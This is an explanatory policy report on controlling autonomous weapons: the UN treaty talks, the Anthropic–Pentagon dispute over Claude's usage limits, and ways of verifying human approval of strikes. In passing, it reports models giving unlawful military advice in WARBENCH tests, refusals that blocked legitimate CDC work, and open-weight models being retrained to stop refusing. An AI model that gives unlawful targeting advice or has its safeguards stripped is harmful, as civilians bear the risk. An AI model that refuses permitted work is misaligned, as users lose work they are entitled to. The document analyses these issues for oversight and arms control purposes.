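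The ICRC's wording would outlaw a drone that finds and attacks people by itself, however well it recognized uniforms. It covers weapons "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", which echoes the definition of an antipersonnel mine in the 1997 treaty banning those mines. It would also cover a ship's gun if the crew set it to fire at swimmers.

This ban would restrict armies the most, because much of the fighting at a front where signals are jammed is against infantry. The law protects soldiers who are wounded or trying to surrender as well as civilians, and a trench ten kilometers from the nearest village may contain such soldiers even if, as a commander could argue, it contains no civilians. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which the risk to them would not be significant. It also fears that police forces and armed groups would acquire such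 weapons. Under the ban, an army could still use drones against soldiers whom an operator had selected.

### Who wants a treaty

Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed treaty negotiations before the CCW's main conference in November 2026, according to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Austria fears that without common rules each government will interpret the law in its own way. Panama argues that human control is needed to establish who is legally responsible when an autonomous weapon does something that would be a war crime. Campaigners and many states favor a standard of "meaningful human control" but have not agreed on a definition.

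The United States prefers to clarify existing law. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* records that, at a preparatory meeting in September, the US delegate asked for several more years of expert work, with subgroups on technical and legal questions and voluntary exchanges about national practice. This would keep the discussion close to how the weapons work, but it would also leave armed forces free to field them in the meantime. Austria had already told the meeting that another round of discussion would not settle the remaining disputes.

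Russia told the same meeting that it saw no convincing case for new prohibitions and that autonomous weapons could reduce harm in war. It accepts the need for human control but wants each state to decide what form that control takes. Other governments would then find it hard to show that Russia had too little control over a weapon.

Israel also considers existing law sufficient. Its delegate in Geneva objected to wording that might require a person to judge the legality of each use, arguing that people can also exercise judgment earlier, when they design a weapon or plan a mission. That argument holds for a missile-defense system that protects a ship at sea, but it is less convincing for a drone over a town, because a designer can't know who will be in the street.

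China has long said it favors some limits on lethal autonomous weapons, but has defined them very narrowly. Its 2018 position paper for the CCW listed five features of such a weapon, including that nobody can stop it once it has started and that it can learn to do things its makers did not expect. A drone with an off switch would fall outside that definition. In September 2026 China welcomed the experts' much broader definition and asked for a next step that every state could accept.

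Ukraine has reasons both to want limits and to avoid them. Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026) reports that Ukrainian drones can increasingly choose their own targets when Russian jamming cuts off their operators. Giving this up would hurt a country short of soldiers, and the worst outcome for Ukraine would be a treaty that it obeyed and Russia ignored. But Ukrainians are also among the victims of autonomous drones. In July 2026 a fully autonomous Russian drone killed three civilians, reportedly the first documented case of its kind in Ukraine, according to War on the Rocks' *The United Kingdom’s Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* (2026). Ukraine's own ban on fully autonomous attacks on people resembles part of the ICRC's proposal, though officials have discussed relaxing the ban.

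### Did Britain decide to let AI choose targets?

Semafor, citing the Financial Times, reported on June 1, 2026, that British officials were considering whether to drop a requirement that humans always choose targets. According to the Greek news site in.gr (2026), Al Carns, then armed forces minister, said in the interview behind this report that it must be possible to take the human out of the process when necessary, because Britain's adversaries would not accept the same restrictions. He added that this did not conflict with government policy.

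Carns was probably right about the policy. The 2022 text requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. It does not require a person to choose each target, and officials could argue that setting a search area and a time limit was enough involvement in some contexts. The news reports therefore described a stricter rule than Britain had. The ministry says it does not intend to develop a fully autonomous weapon, but that statement does not specify how much autonomy makes a weapon "fully" autonomous.

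Andy Burnham became Britain's prime minister in the summer, and no change to the 2022 policy had become public by early December. After the November conference, the defense minister Luke Pollard told Parliament that weapons which select and engage targets would still need human involvement, according to UA.News' *UK backs UN work on autonomous weapons document*. This confirms the existing standard but does not make it stricter.

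### What the experts agreed on September 4

A group of government experts spent 30 days over three years working on "elements of an instrument", a phrase that leaves open whether the instrument will be a treaty. They adopted their report by consensus on Friday, September 4, 2026, stopping the clock as the meeting ran into early Saturday.

Paragraph 25 defines a lethal autonomous weapon by what it can do. According to a United Nations transcript, the group's chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, said before the adoption that the words "is capable of" govern the whole definition, whatever purpose the weapon was built for. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 also considers how the owner intends to use a weapon, so Anduril's Altius would probably count as autonomous under paragraph 25 but semi-autonomous under the directive.

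In den Bosch also addressed the scattered tank formation. The "specific group of targets" in paragraph 25, much like the Pentagon's "specific target group", must be one that people have picked, not a class from which the system chooses. A system sent into a kill box with orders to destroy tanks therefore falls under the definition. A swarm sent after ten particular tanks may not, but his explanation does not settle whether that changes once the drones lose sight of them.

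The hardest argument was over human control. Earlier drafts used the phrase "human judgment and control", which Israel thought might suggest that a person must control the weapon continuously. The chair proposed "control and human judgment" instead. Pakistan objected that if only judgment was described as human, someone could read the text as allowing a machine to control itself. Norway called the new word order a major concession but was willing to consider it if the rest of the text made the human role clear.

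The final text uses the new order and allows people to exercise control directly or indirectly. An officer who sets a drone's search area before launch could be exercising indirect control even if nobody can reach the drone afterwards. Before the adoption, Türkiye said it did not read the text as requiring constant human control or creating any new legal duty. On that reading, the Geneva standard is about as flexible as the American one.

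The report affirms that compliance with the law requires human control and judgment, and restricts systems that can't comply, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026). The group says that Russia, the United States and others weakened the text in several places:

- It no longer refers to the design and development of weapons.
- It covers only international humanitarian law, rather than all international law.
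- It leaves out ethical considerations.
- It drops predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability.

The last of these cuts matters most for the ICRC's proposal, because a ban on unpredictable weapons needs some way to judge predictability. According to In den Bosch's summary, the text still requires that people can understand a weapon's use and its expected effects in different circumstances. This keeps part of the idea, but testers would find such understanding harder to measure than reliable target identification.

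Two of the ICRC's main demands had disappeared even earlier. The draft circulated in July contained no ban on targeting people, and it omitted a provision from earlier drafts that limited targets to military objectives by nature. In another United Nations transcript, in den Bosch said he later removed one paragraph because "shall" sounded too much like a treaty to some delegations, while "should" might weaken duties that states already have. Austria, which supports a treaty, complained that a few delegations had demanded fundamental changes at the last minute, but it joined the consensus because it wanted a basis for negotiations.

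### The vote and the November conference

Support for new rules grew quickly. In September 2025, 42 states said they were ready to move toward negotiating an instrument, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 5*, a newsletter on disarmament talks. A year later, Human Rights Watch counted 76 states that supported negotiations on binding rules. Of these, 70 were among the CCW's 128 parties (55%).

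In October 2026, the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee voted 163 to five for a resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument. Hürriyet Daily News (2026) reported that the United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea voted against it. The resolution is not binding, and some of the 163 governments may want rules without wanting a treaty. Still, the vote shows how isolated the opponents are in a forum where each state has one vote.

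The CCW's Review Conference opened in Geneva on November 16. The CCW takes decisions by consensus, so one government can block a proposal that all the others support. Russian objections over procedure led to the cancellation of several formal meetings, diplomats said in The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026). The conference never formally reviewed the convention. It was due to end on Friday, November 20, but delegates did not reach agreement until after four o'clock the next morning.

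They gave the expert group two more years, 2027 and 2028, to "elaborate" an instrument on how humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons. The experts are to recommend its legal form in 2028, which may be a binding protocol. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a binding treaty by the end of 2026. Anews reported that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, told reporters the possibility of a binding treaty was "still open". The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity.

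The consensus rule explains much of this result. Without an agreement, the expert group would have had no new mandate, which would have suited governments that want no new rules. Treaty supporters therefore had to settle for wording that opponents could accept, and the question of legal force was the easiest to postpone. Five years earlier, the 2021 Review Conference had also sent the issue back to experts after opposition from Russia, the United States and others, according to Stern's *Internationale Gemeinschaft scheitert mit Ächtung sogenannter Killer-Roboter*. This time, however, the experts have an agreed text to start from and an instrument to write.

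The opponents had some reason to compromise too. If the conference had collapsed, the states seeking a treaty could have tried to negotiate one through the General Assembly, where their opponents have no veto. Russia had told the September meeting that moving the issue to another forum would be counterproductive, which may be why it accepted a mandate that mentions a binding protocol. According to the Greek site InfoCom, a diplomat from a country that wants new law told reporters the outcome was disappointing but could have been much worse.

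A treaty written outside the CCW, without Russia, the United States and Israel, could contain the ban on targeting people, but it would not bind the armies that most need restraining. India and South Africa warned against splitting the work between forums. But if the experts again fail to agree on legal force in 2028, the states that want a treaty will have little to gain by continuing to wait for consensus.

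### Software that recommends targets

These proposals would do little to limit the planning and targeting software described earlier, because the expert text concerns weapons that can identify, select and engage a target without human intervention. If a program recommends a truck as a target and an officer approves the recommendation after 20 seconds, the system falls outside that definition, though the general law of war still applies to the strike.

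An AI algorithm reportedly identified the target in the American strike on a girls' school in Iran, and human oversight did not catch the error, according to War on the Rocks. If so, a treaty based on the expert text would not have applied to the strike, even if every state had signed it. Meanwhile, armies are buying much more of this software. In January 2026 Britain named 26 companies that will develop decision-support tools for its Asgard targeting program over four years, according to Computer Weekly's *UK MoD awards more than two dozen contracts for AI targeting systems* (2026). The contracts cover the "Decide" part of a cycle of sensing, deciding and attacking.

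Other international efforts cover such software, but only with voluntary commitments. The Netherlands and South Korea started a series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in The Hague in February 2023, and the summits have since become more specific about what armies should do. More than 50 states, including the United States and China, supported the first call to action. About 60 endorsed a more detailed Blueprint for Action in Seoul in September 2024, but China did not. In A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 states present endorsed the final document, and they did not include the United States or China, the two countries with the most military AI.

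The United States launched its own Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy at the first summit. More than 50 states had endorsed it by the end of 2024, but Russia and China had not. It covers military AI from weapons to decision support. States that endorse it promise to have senior officials oversee high-consequence uses, test systems for clearly defined purposes, and train users to understand a system's limits and resist automation bias. They also promise safeguards such as the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways.

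For a system like Lavender, these promises address some of the right problems. Testers would have to measure the error rate for the army's intended purpose, and analysts would learn when not to trust a score. But the declaration doesn't specify how long an analyst must spend on a name or what independent evidence is needed, and no inspector checks whether states comply. Its main use may be as a standard to which officers and lawmakers can hold their own government.

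### Keeping people in charge of nuclear launches

Governments have been more definite about nuclear weapons. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France promised to keep human control and involvement for all actions "critical to informing and executing" decisions to use them. In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Russia joined neither statement. The REAIM blueprint repeats the broader 2022 wording. The first version of the American declaration also included that wording, but the revised version of November 2023 did not.

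The 2022 promise is broader than the agreement between Biden and Xi because it covers "informing" a decision, which includes the warnings and assessments that reach a president. It should therefore also keep people involved when software reports incoming missiles. The Biden-Xi agreement mentions only the decision itself, so a president could keep to it by deciding personally, within a few minutes, based on a warning that no human analyst had checked.

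Even the broader promise allows AI in early warning, since a person can be involved without independently verifying the data. Nuclear-armed states also keep their command systems secret, which makes either commitment very hard for others to check. But these states give up comparatively little by keeping a person in charge of a launch, because none of them wants a computer to start a nuclear war by mistake. Similar promises about conventional targeting are much harder to obtain, because commanders who use AI against trucks and tanks expect a daily advantage from it.

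## Limits set by AI companies in military contracts

In February 2026, the American AI company Anthropic refused to let the US military use its Claude models in fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon then banned the company's products, and the two sides have been in court since.

### What a supplier can see and stop

A supplier can write limits into the contract, train the model to refuse certain tasks, keep the model on computers it controls, or stop supplying it. How well these methods work depends on where the model runs. In the commercial version of Claude, automatic safeguards can detect activity that Anthropic considers harmful and sometimes intervene. On a classified network, the military or a contractor runs its own copy of the model, in a version called Claude Gov. Software there still records a risk score for each prompt but can't intervene,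 and Anthropic can't see the scores or the prompts. Judge Rita Lin set out these details in the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), drawing on an Anthropic executive's declaration that the government did not rebut.

| Method | On the supplier's servers | On a classified network |
|---|---|---|
| Contract terms | The supplier can compare use with the terms | The supplier learns of a breach only if someone reports it |
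| Trained refusals | The model can refuse, and the supplier may notice | The model can refuse, but the supplier doesn't see it |
| Control of the computers | The supplier can monitor users and block them | The military or its contractor has control |
| Withdrawal | The supplier can cut off access | The supplier can withhold new models and support, but the installed copy keeps working |

Of these limits, only trained refusals still work inside a classified network without anyone's cooperation, but they depend on the information in the model's input. Suppose a targeting program sends the model a photograph of the truck near the village, with a prompt asking whether it shows a military vehicle. Nothing in the prompt shows whether the answer will go to an officer or straight to a munition. A model trained to refuse autonomous killing might therefore answer when it should not, or refuse an analyst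 who is only sorting pictures. Refusals have hindered legitimate users before. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude rejected some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem.

The Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new Claude model before installing it. Tests should reveal frequent refusals but could miss rare ones. If a model refused one in 1,000 requests of a certain kind, a test with 299 such requests would produce no refusals about 74% of the time (0.999²⁹⁹). A system that sent 10,000 such requests a day would get about ten refusals.

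### From a $200 million agreement to an ultimatum

American defense and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The terms for military use allowed offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis, but always excluded lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

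That fall the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave the company's reasons on February 26 in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026). He wrote that the best AI systems were not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons, and that using them this way would endanger American troops and civilians. He did not rule out such weapons forever, writing that they might prove critical to national defense and that Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon on making them more reliable. His objection to surveillance was more about the law. The government can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without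 a warrant, and AI could combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life.

Amodei described fully autonomous weapons as those that "take humans out of the loop entirely". That is narrower than the Pentagon's definition, which includes weapons whose attacks an officer can veto. Anthropic's exclusion might therefore have allowed Claude to run a weapon if an officer had ten seconds to veto each attack.

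The government objected mainly to needing a supplier's permission. In a March 2 memo, Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, wrote that Anthropic's terms would constrain the military beyond what the law requires, and that the company could disable Claude or change its behavior during a war. He also accused Anthropic of seeking "an approval role in the operational decision chain". Michael later said that Anthropic's leaders had stated at a December 2025 meeting that the military would have to call them in real time to get an exception. That would be unworkable for a ship's crew with 83 seconds to stop a missile. But Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought control over operations beyond its usage policy.

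Michael's other complaint was that an Anthropic executive had asked a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation. Anthropic submitted media reports to the court identifying the operation as the January capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro, according to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026). Before the ban, Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to that use.

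On February 24, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei and gave him until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses. Otherwise Hegseth would designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, or might invoke the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without restrictions. Amodei called these threats contradictory, since one treated Claude as a danger and the other as essential.

Neither the Pentagon nor Anthropic said it wanted AI weapons that operate without human involvement. The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said the military did not want to use AI to develop them, according to the German broadcaster DW. But he was describing the military's current intentions, and a contract term would also have bound it if those intentions changed. The Pentagon sent new contract language, but an Anthropic spokesperson said it came with "legalese that would allow those safeguards to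 be disregarded at will", according to Fortune's *Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei a liar with a God complex* (2026).

### Two designations, two courts

On February 27, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the military six months to phase it out. Hegseth also announced that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic, which would have barred a firm that sold boots to the Army from using Claude to answer customers' emails.

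Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk on March 3, under two laws. The next morning Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." No deal followed, and on March 9 Anthropic sued in two courts.

| | District court, California | Appeals court, Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252, on national security systems | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
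| Who must pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage or "otherwise subvert" a system | Sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Why the government acted | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Ruling | August 27: unlawful | September 25: lawful, by two votes to one |

In California, Lin ruled that the government had violated Anthropic's rights to free speech and due process. The government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, and that no statute authorized the ban on commercial dealings. Lin also found no sign that Hegseth had seriously considered milder measures, which the law required him to do. Her final order made an earlier injunction against the government permanent, according to the law firm Jones Walker.

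In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit majority reasoned that Anthropic manipulates Claude whenever it trains the model to refuse a task, whatever its motive. The judges did not doubt the company's "noble intentions". But because Anthropic could enforce its contract terms through training, they found it reasonable to fear that a "critical defense system" might "fail to engage", according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. By then the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could alter an installed copy. The court considered it enough that the company had trained the model and could in theory supply updates, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

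Future models could contain unwelcome refusals, but the evidence that Claude would fail in combat was weak. It included the refusals at the health agency, which had used the commercial model, and the question about an operation that Anthropic did not object to. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had meant to stop sabotage and deception, not openly stated restrictions. The majority's reading could also cover ordinary software. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, a company that can cut off customers who don't pay might count as a supply chain risk.

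The courts also drew opposite conclusions about motive from mostly the same events. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) quotes the Washington majority, which noted that the Pentagon had worked with Anthropic through years of public advocacy and acted only when talks failed. Lin noted that the restrictions had been in place for two years without the Pentagon treating them as a security risk. Michael's memo supports both readings, because in it Michael complains about both the contract terms and Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

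On October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and on November 18 the government urged the court to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The request was still pending in late November. Since 2018 the full court has reversed panel rulings that favored the executive in three major cases, and Morse expects it to take this case too (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). Unless the full court rules for Anthropic, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and out of its contractors' work on Pentagon contracts. The California injunction blocks the wider ban.

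Michael has since described the dispute as broader than it was. On November 20 he told CNBC that Anthropic's terms forbid "battlefield management applications" and weapons development, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The court record lists only two remaining exclusions, neither of which covers weapons development in general.

### What other suppliers accepted

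On January 9, 2026, Hegseth ordered officials to put the words "any lawful use" into every Pentagon contract for AI services. The order applies to OpenAI and Google as well as Anthropic. At the February meeting, he told Amodei that the Pentagon had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns.

OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon on February 27, the day of the ban. In a leaked message to his staff, Amodei dismissed the "safety layer" that OpenAI and the Pentagon had reportedly agreed on as "safety theater". He later apologized for its tone in *Where things stand with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) and said the message did not reflect his considered views. The message suggests that a supplier can accept the Pentagon's phrase and still negotiate technical protections, but it is poor evidence of how well OpenAI's safeguards work because an angry rival wrote it. Some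 employees of OpenAI and Google supported Anthropic in court, though only in a personal capacity.

Anthropic's term would bar Claude from choosing the tank-hunting drone's targets beyond radio range, even after the Pentagon's senior officials had approved the weapon. The phrase "any lawful use" doesn't mention autonomous weapons, so it would allow the same drone if its use complied with the law. The Pentagon can also rewrite Directive 3000.09, as Trump's June memorandum ordered, so a supplier that accepts the phrase also accepts policy changes it can't predict.

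### Who should decide?

The case for leaving these decisions to the government rests on accountability, since voters can remove a president but not a chief executive who dislikes a particular war. A Pentagon official told NOTUS that the operator and the chain of command are responsible for the lawful use of any AI tool. Officers who must answer for an attack have good reason to object when someone outside the chain of command can stop it. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* argues that a supplier able to withhold or alter critical technology creates a risk for the military even if it intends no sabotage.

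This argument is strongest against a company that judges operations one by one. Amodei agreed that military decisions belong to the military, and said Anthropic's exclusions covered broad types of use, which the Pentagon knew about in advance. An elected government's authority over its forces also doesn't entitle it to a particular company's product. The government can buy elsewhere, and Lin noted that nobody disputed the Pentagon's right to do so. Her ruling addressed the penalties that went beyond ending the business relationship.

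Anthropic's argument about reliability is a familiar one in engineering. A company that knows its helicopter's rotor ices up above a certain altitude should warn the army, and may refuse to sell the helicopter for mountain rescue. The army might still test the helicopter, accept the risk and fly it anyway. Knowing about the ice gives the company a strong reason to warn the army or decline the sale, but a weaker reason to control what a fully informed buyer does afterwards. But when a weapon fails, it may kill civilians who never accepted the risk, which strengthens the case for refusing to sell.

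Anthropic's main stated reason for refusing to allow Claude in autonomous weapons is reliability. It would lose that reason if Claude passed demanding tests as part of such a weapon, and its offer of joint research suggests that it accepted this. Better performance would not answer its objection to mass surveillance, because a more capable model would make such surveillance easier. That objection is a judgment about what the law ought to forbid, and elected legislators have a stronger claim than a company to make that judgment.

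### Changing suppliers

OpenAI made a deal with the Pentagon within hours of Anthropic's refusal, so the military still had access to AI. Replacing Claude throughout the military took longer. The Pentagon gave its offices 180 days to remove it, and Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* mentions a later deadline of September 30. Hegseth had praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities". A supplier with a clearly better model can set the military back by refusing, but only until competitors catch up or engineers finish replacing its model.

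An army can also use an open-weight model, whose maker has published its trained parameters for anyone to download. The maker can't see what the army does with its copy or take it back, and engineers can retrain the model to stop refusing requests. A license might forbid military use, but to enforce it the maker would have to discover the breach and sue a government.

Switching models can reduce legal compliance as well as capability. In the *WARBENCH* tests, the three large open-weight models gave unlawful advice two to three times as often as Claude Opus 4.6. A supplier's refusal could therefore leave civilians worse off if it leads an army to switch to a model that gives unlawful advice more often.

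Anthropic's terms also allowed most military uses of AI. According to NOTUS, Claude reportedly helped orchestrate 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours of the war against Iran, an average of one every 86 seconds. If people approved those attacks, however briefly, Anthropic's exclusion of fully autonomous weapons would not have covered them. A supplier could instead require a minimum review time or independent evidence for each target, but it could not check compliance on a classified network. Congress could impose such a requirement regardless of which model the Pentagon used. Horowitz, who led the last revision of the Directive, told NOTUS that Congress could make a difference by legislating on human decisions about the use of force.

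## Why limits are hard to enforce

Most of the limits described so far depend on whether a person or a program chose the target. But the same drone can often attack either way, and the only difference may be a software setting or the crew's orders. Enforcing such a limit therefore requires finding out how the target was chosen, and that decision leaves little evidence.

Anduril said its Altius drone had demonstrated "autonomous coordinated strike" and target recognition, Defense Daily reported. The company has marketed the drone with an operator on the loop, although in the field an operator reportedly approves each attack, as Just Security notes. Palmer Luckey, Anduril's founder, gave Australian Defence Magazine the example of a helicopter pilot who is alerted when a drone finds something like a missile launcher and can push a button to have the drone destroy it.

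Public accounts of the Altius don't show whether its software requires the button press or whether crews just have orders to wait for it. An army could remove the step with a new order if only orders require it, but would otherwise need new software. An inspector looking at the drone on its launcher couldn't tell whether the software requires the step.

### What happened in Libya?

The evidence may be no better after an attack. In late March 2020, forces of Libya's UN-backed government went on the offensive and pursued the retreating troops of Khalifa Haftar, a rival commander. In the 2021 report that started the dispute over the Kargu-2, a UN panel wrote that drones "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" had hunted down convoys and soldiers. It also wrote that the autonomous systems "were programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity".

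The panel's use of "or" leaves unclear which aircraft made which attack, and a drone that can work without a link may still have had one. The same offensive used howitzers and rocket launchers, so a shell may have caused damage that observers blamed on a drone. *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Rešlová's case study for teaching the law of war, reprints the panel's text beside an article from The Verge, which notes that the panel never stated outright that unsupervised machines had killed anyone.

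Two specialists quoted there disagreed about the passage. Zachary Kallenborn thought it "heavily implies" that the drones used machine learning to find targets. Jack McDonald of King's College London would say only that the Kargu-2 could be used autonomously. STM advertised onboard algorithms that worked against vehicles and people, but EurAsian Times reported its chief executive as saying that an operator presses a button and can cancel the attack until the last moment. Both descriptions could be true if the drone has one autonomous mode and one controlled by an operator.

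Video from the ground would not show whether a Kargu-2 drone was operating autonomously. "The Kargu-2 used autonomously will look exactly like a Kargu-2 used manually," Kallenborn told The Verge. Even taking the weapon apart won't always reveal what it can do, according to *Libya’s UAV Strike Should Galvanize Efforts to Do Something About Autonomous Weapons*, a commentary from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute.

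Wreckage is more useful as evidence when no operator could have flown the drone. The Russian drone that killed three Ukrainian civilians in July 2026 flew with about five others toward a gas station in the city of Zaporizhzhia, 14 kilometers from the front. It missed and hit the wall of an apartment building. Investigators found cameras in the drones but no antennas to connect them to an operator. According to Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine*, two of the drones contained a small commercial computer with unencrypted software, so specialists could read what the drones had been trained to attack. The one that hit the building was probably targeting propane tanks.

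This evidence is much stronger than that from the Libyan case, although Meduza's *NYT* (2026) explains that it comes from Ukrainian officials and experts who spoke to The New York Times. The investigators would also have learned much less if Russia had encrypted the software or fitted an ordinary radio.

### Reviews by the army that wants the weapon

The oldest remedy is to have each country review its own weapons. A 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions requires its members to determine whether a new weapon would break international law. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac, 2021) counts these reviews among the existing limits on autonomous weapons. A serious review can stop a military from fielding a drone that mistakes tractors for tanks.

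A weapons review helps a government that wants to obey the law, but it gives rivals little reason to believe that the government does. It shows only that the country's own officials were satisfied with one version of the weapon for one use, and those officials choose the tests and can keep the results secret. The American rules for approving autonomous weapons are public, but the Congressional Research Service notes that senior officials have not confirmed whether the United States has developed any such weapons.

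### A sealed record of each approval

Gubrud and Altmann (2013), in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, considered it virtually impossible to prove that a weapon has no autonomous mode. They proposed checking afterwards whether a person had ordered a particular attack. If the officer approved a strike on the truck near the village, their scheme would work like this:

1. The control station saves what the officer saw, a video of the officer's hands on the controls, the commands, and codes that identify the operator and the responsible commander.
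2. Software turns this file into a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters even one bit of the file. Nobody can reconstruct the file from the hash.
3. A "glass box", a recorder with a publicly known design, stores the hash and the time.
4. The station sends both to a second glass box on the drone, which also records when the weapon fires.
5. Inspectors from an international body collect the hashes, while the army keeps the file.

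Months later, the inspectors can ask for the file and compute its hash again. If it matches the original hash, nobody has changed the file since the attack. If the drone's box contains the hash and shows a later time for the shot, the drone was in contact with the station and the command came first. *Verification Is Possible* (Altmann, 2024) adds that inspectors could choose attacks at random or select suspicious ones, such as those in which a swarm splits into more groups than the available operators could direct.

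Random checks work well if the army lists every attack. Suppose an army lists 10,000 attacks in a year, and 50 of them had no valid approval. Inspectors who checked 300 at random would have about a 78% chance of finding at least one of the 50. But if the army had left those 50 off the list, the inspectors could check every entry and find nothing wrong.

The same problem affects records of AI in offices. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) examines a firm's claim that a person approves every email its AI agent sends outside the firm. Hashes protect the entries in the agent's log but can't reveal an email that nobody logged. An auditor can find missing emails by comparing the log with the mail gateway, which every outgoing email must pass through. Attacks on a battlefield don't pass through any such point. Inspectors could compare an army's files with its munitions deliveries and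 with reports from people it attacked, but neither source would be complete. They could disprove the army's claim that people approve every attack by finding one exception, but would need a full count of attacks to confirm it.

Zhao also requires an approval to specify the details of the action. For the truck, the record should tie the officer's command to that vehicle at that place and time. A click that approved 20 targets or a kill box would not be enough. No record can show what the officer understood, but the video in Gubrud and Altmann's scheme would show how long the officer looked. That would make a minimum review time enforceable if a government adopted one.

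Drones that explode on their targets are a harder case because the explosion also destroys the recorder. Altmann proposes that such a drone send its data to the control station before impact, and that the station compute both hashes. But the same party would then hold both records. Jamming could also cut off the data during the final dive, so an attack that an officer had properly approved might look unapproved.

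*Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) compares trustworthy records to an aircraft's flight recorder, which outsiders build and open, and records produced by the operator's own software to a logbook written by the crew. The glass boxes would bring military records closer to the flight recorder, provided inspectors could confirm that nobody had tampered with them. Altmann considers the cost negligible, since armed forces already record their remote attacks, but he admits that researchers still need to study cheating systematically. The scheme seems good enough to test now, although it doesn't yet work for the weapons for which it is most needed.

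### What inspectors can see

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* describes how inspectors enforced a 1987 treaty that banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but allowed the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. They told the two apart by measuring the neutrons their warheads gave off. According to the paper, no comparable instrument exists for AI, because methods for interpreting neural networks can't yet produce evidence that experts would generally accept.

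Even a perfect inspection of a system's code would cover only the software installed that day. The YFQ-44A, an uncrewed American jet, has switched from one company's autonomy software to another's mid-flight, according to Hindustan Times. Altmann expects armed forces to reject code inspections as far too intrusive.

Inspectors may do better at test ranges. Gubrud and Altmann argued in 2013 that powerful autonomous weapons would need extensive testing, which is hard to hide. Their argument is still plausible for a swarm meant to sink warships, but much less so for a cheap drone that looks for propane tanks. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates inspections of military production as feasible within two to four years and identifies lack of political will and the loss of secrecy as the main obstacles.

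Governments may also not use the inspection rights they have. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention can demand a "challenge inspection" of another member, but nobody has ever conducted one, according to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025). *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (Wan, Tefera and colleagues, 2026) examined 128 arms control agreements made between 1817 and 2021 and found that nearly 40% had no oversight. Governments concluded 17 agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the following decade. Given this record, they are unlikely to open their drone software to inspection now.

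Another approach is to limit things that inspectors can see or count, such as the number of drones, their range or the weight of their warheads. Such limits can't show who chooses the targets, but they reduce the harm that a hidden autonomous mode could do. The simplest version would ban all armed uncrewed vehicles, since bomb racks and guns are visible. Altmann thinks it is too late for that because about 40 countries have armed drones and won't give them up. Any looser cap would restrict an army that keeps its drones under close human control as much as one that doesn't.

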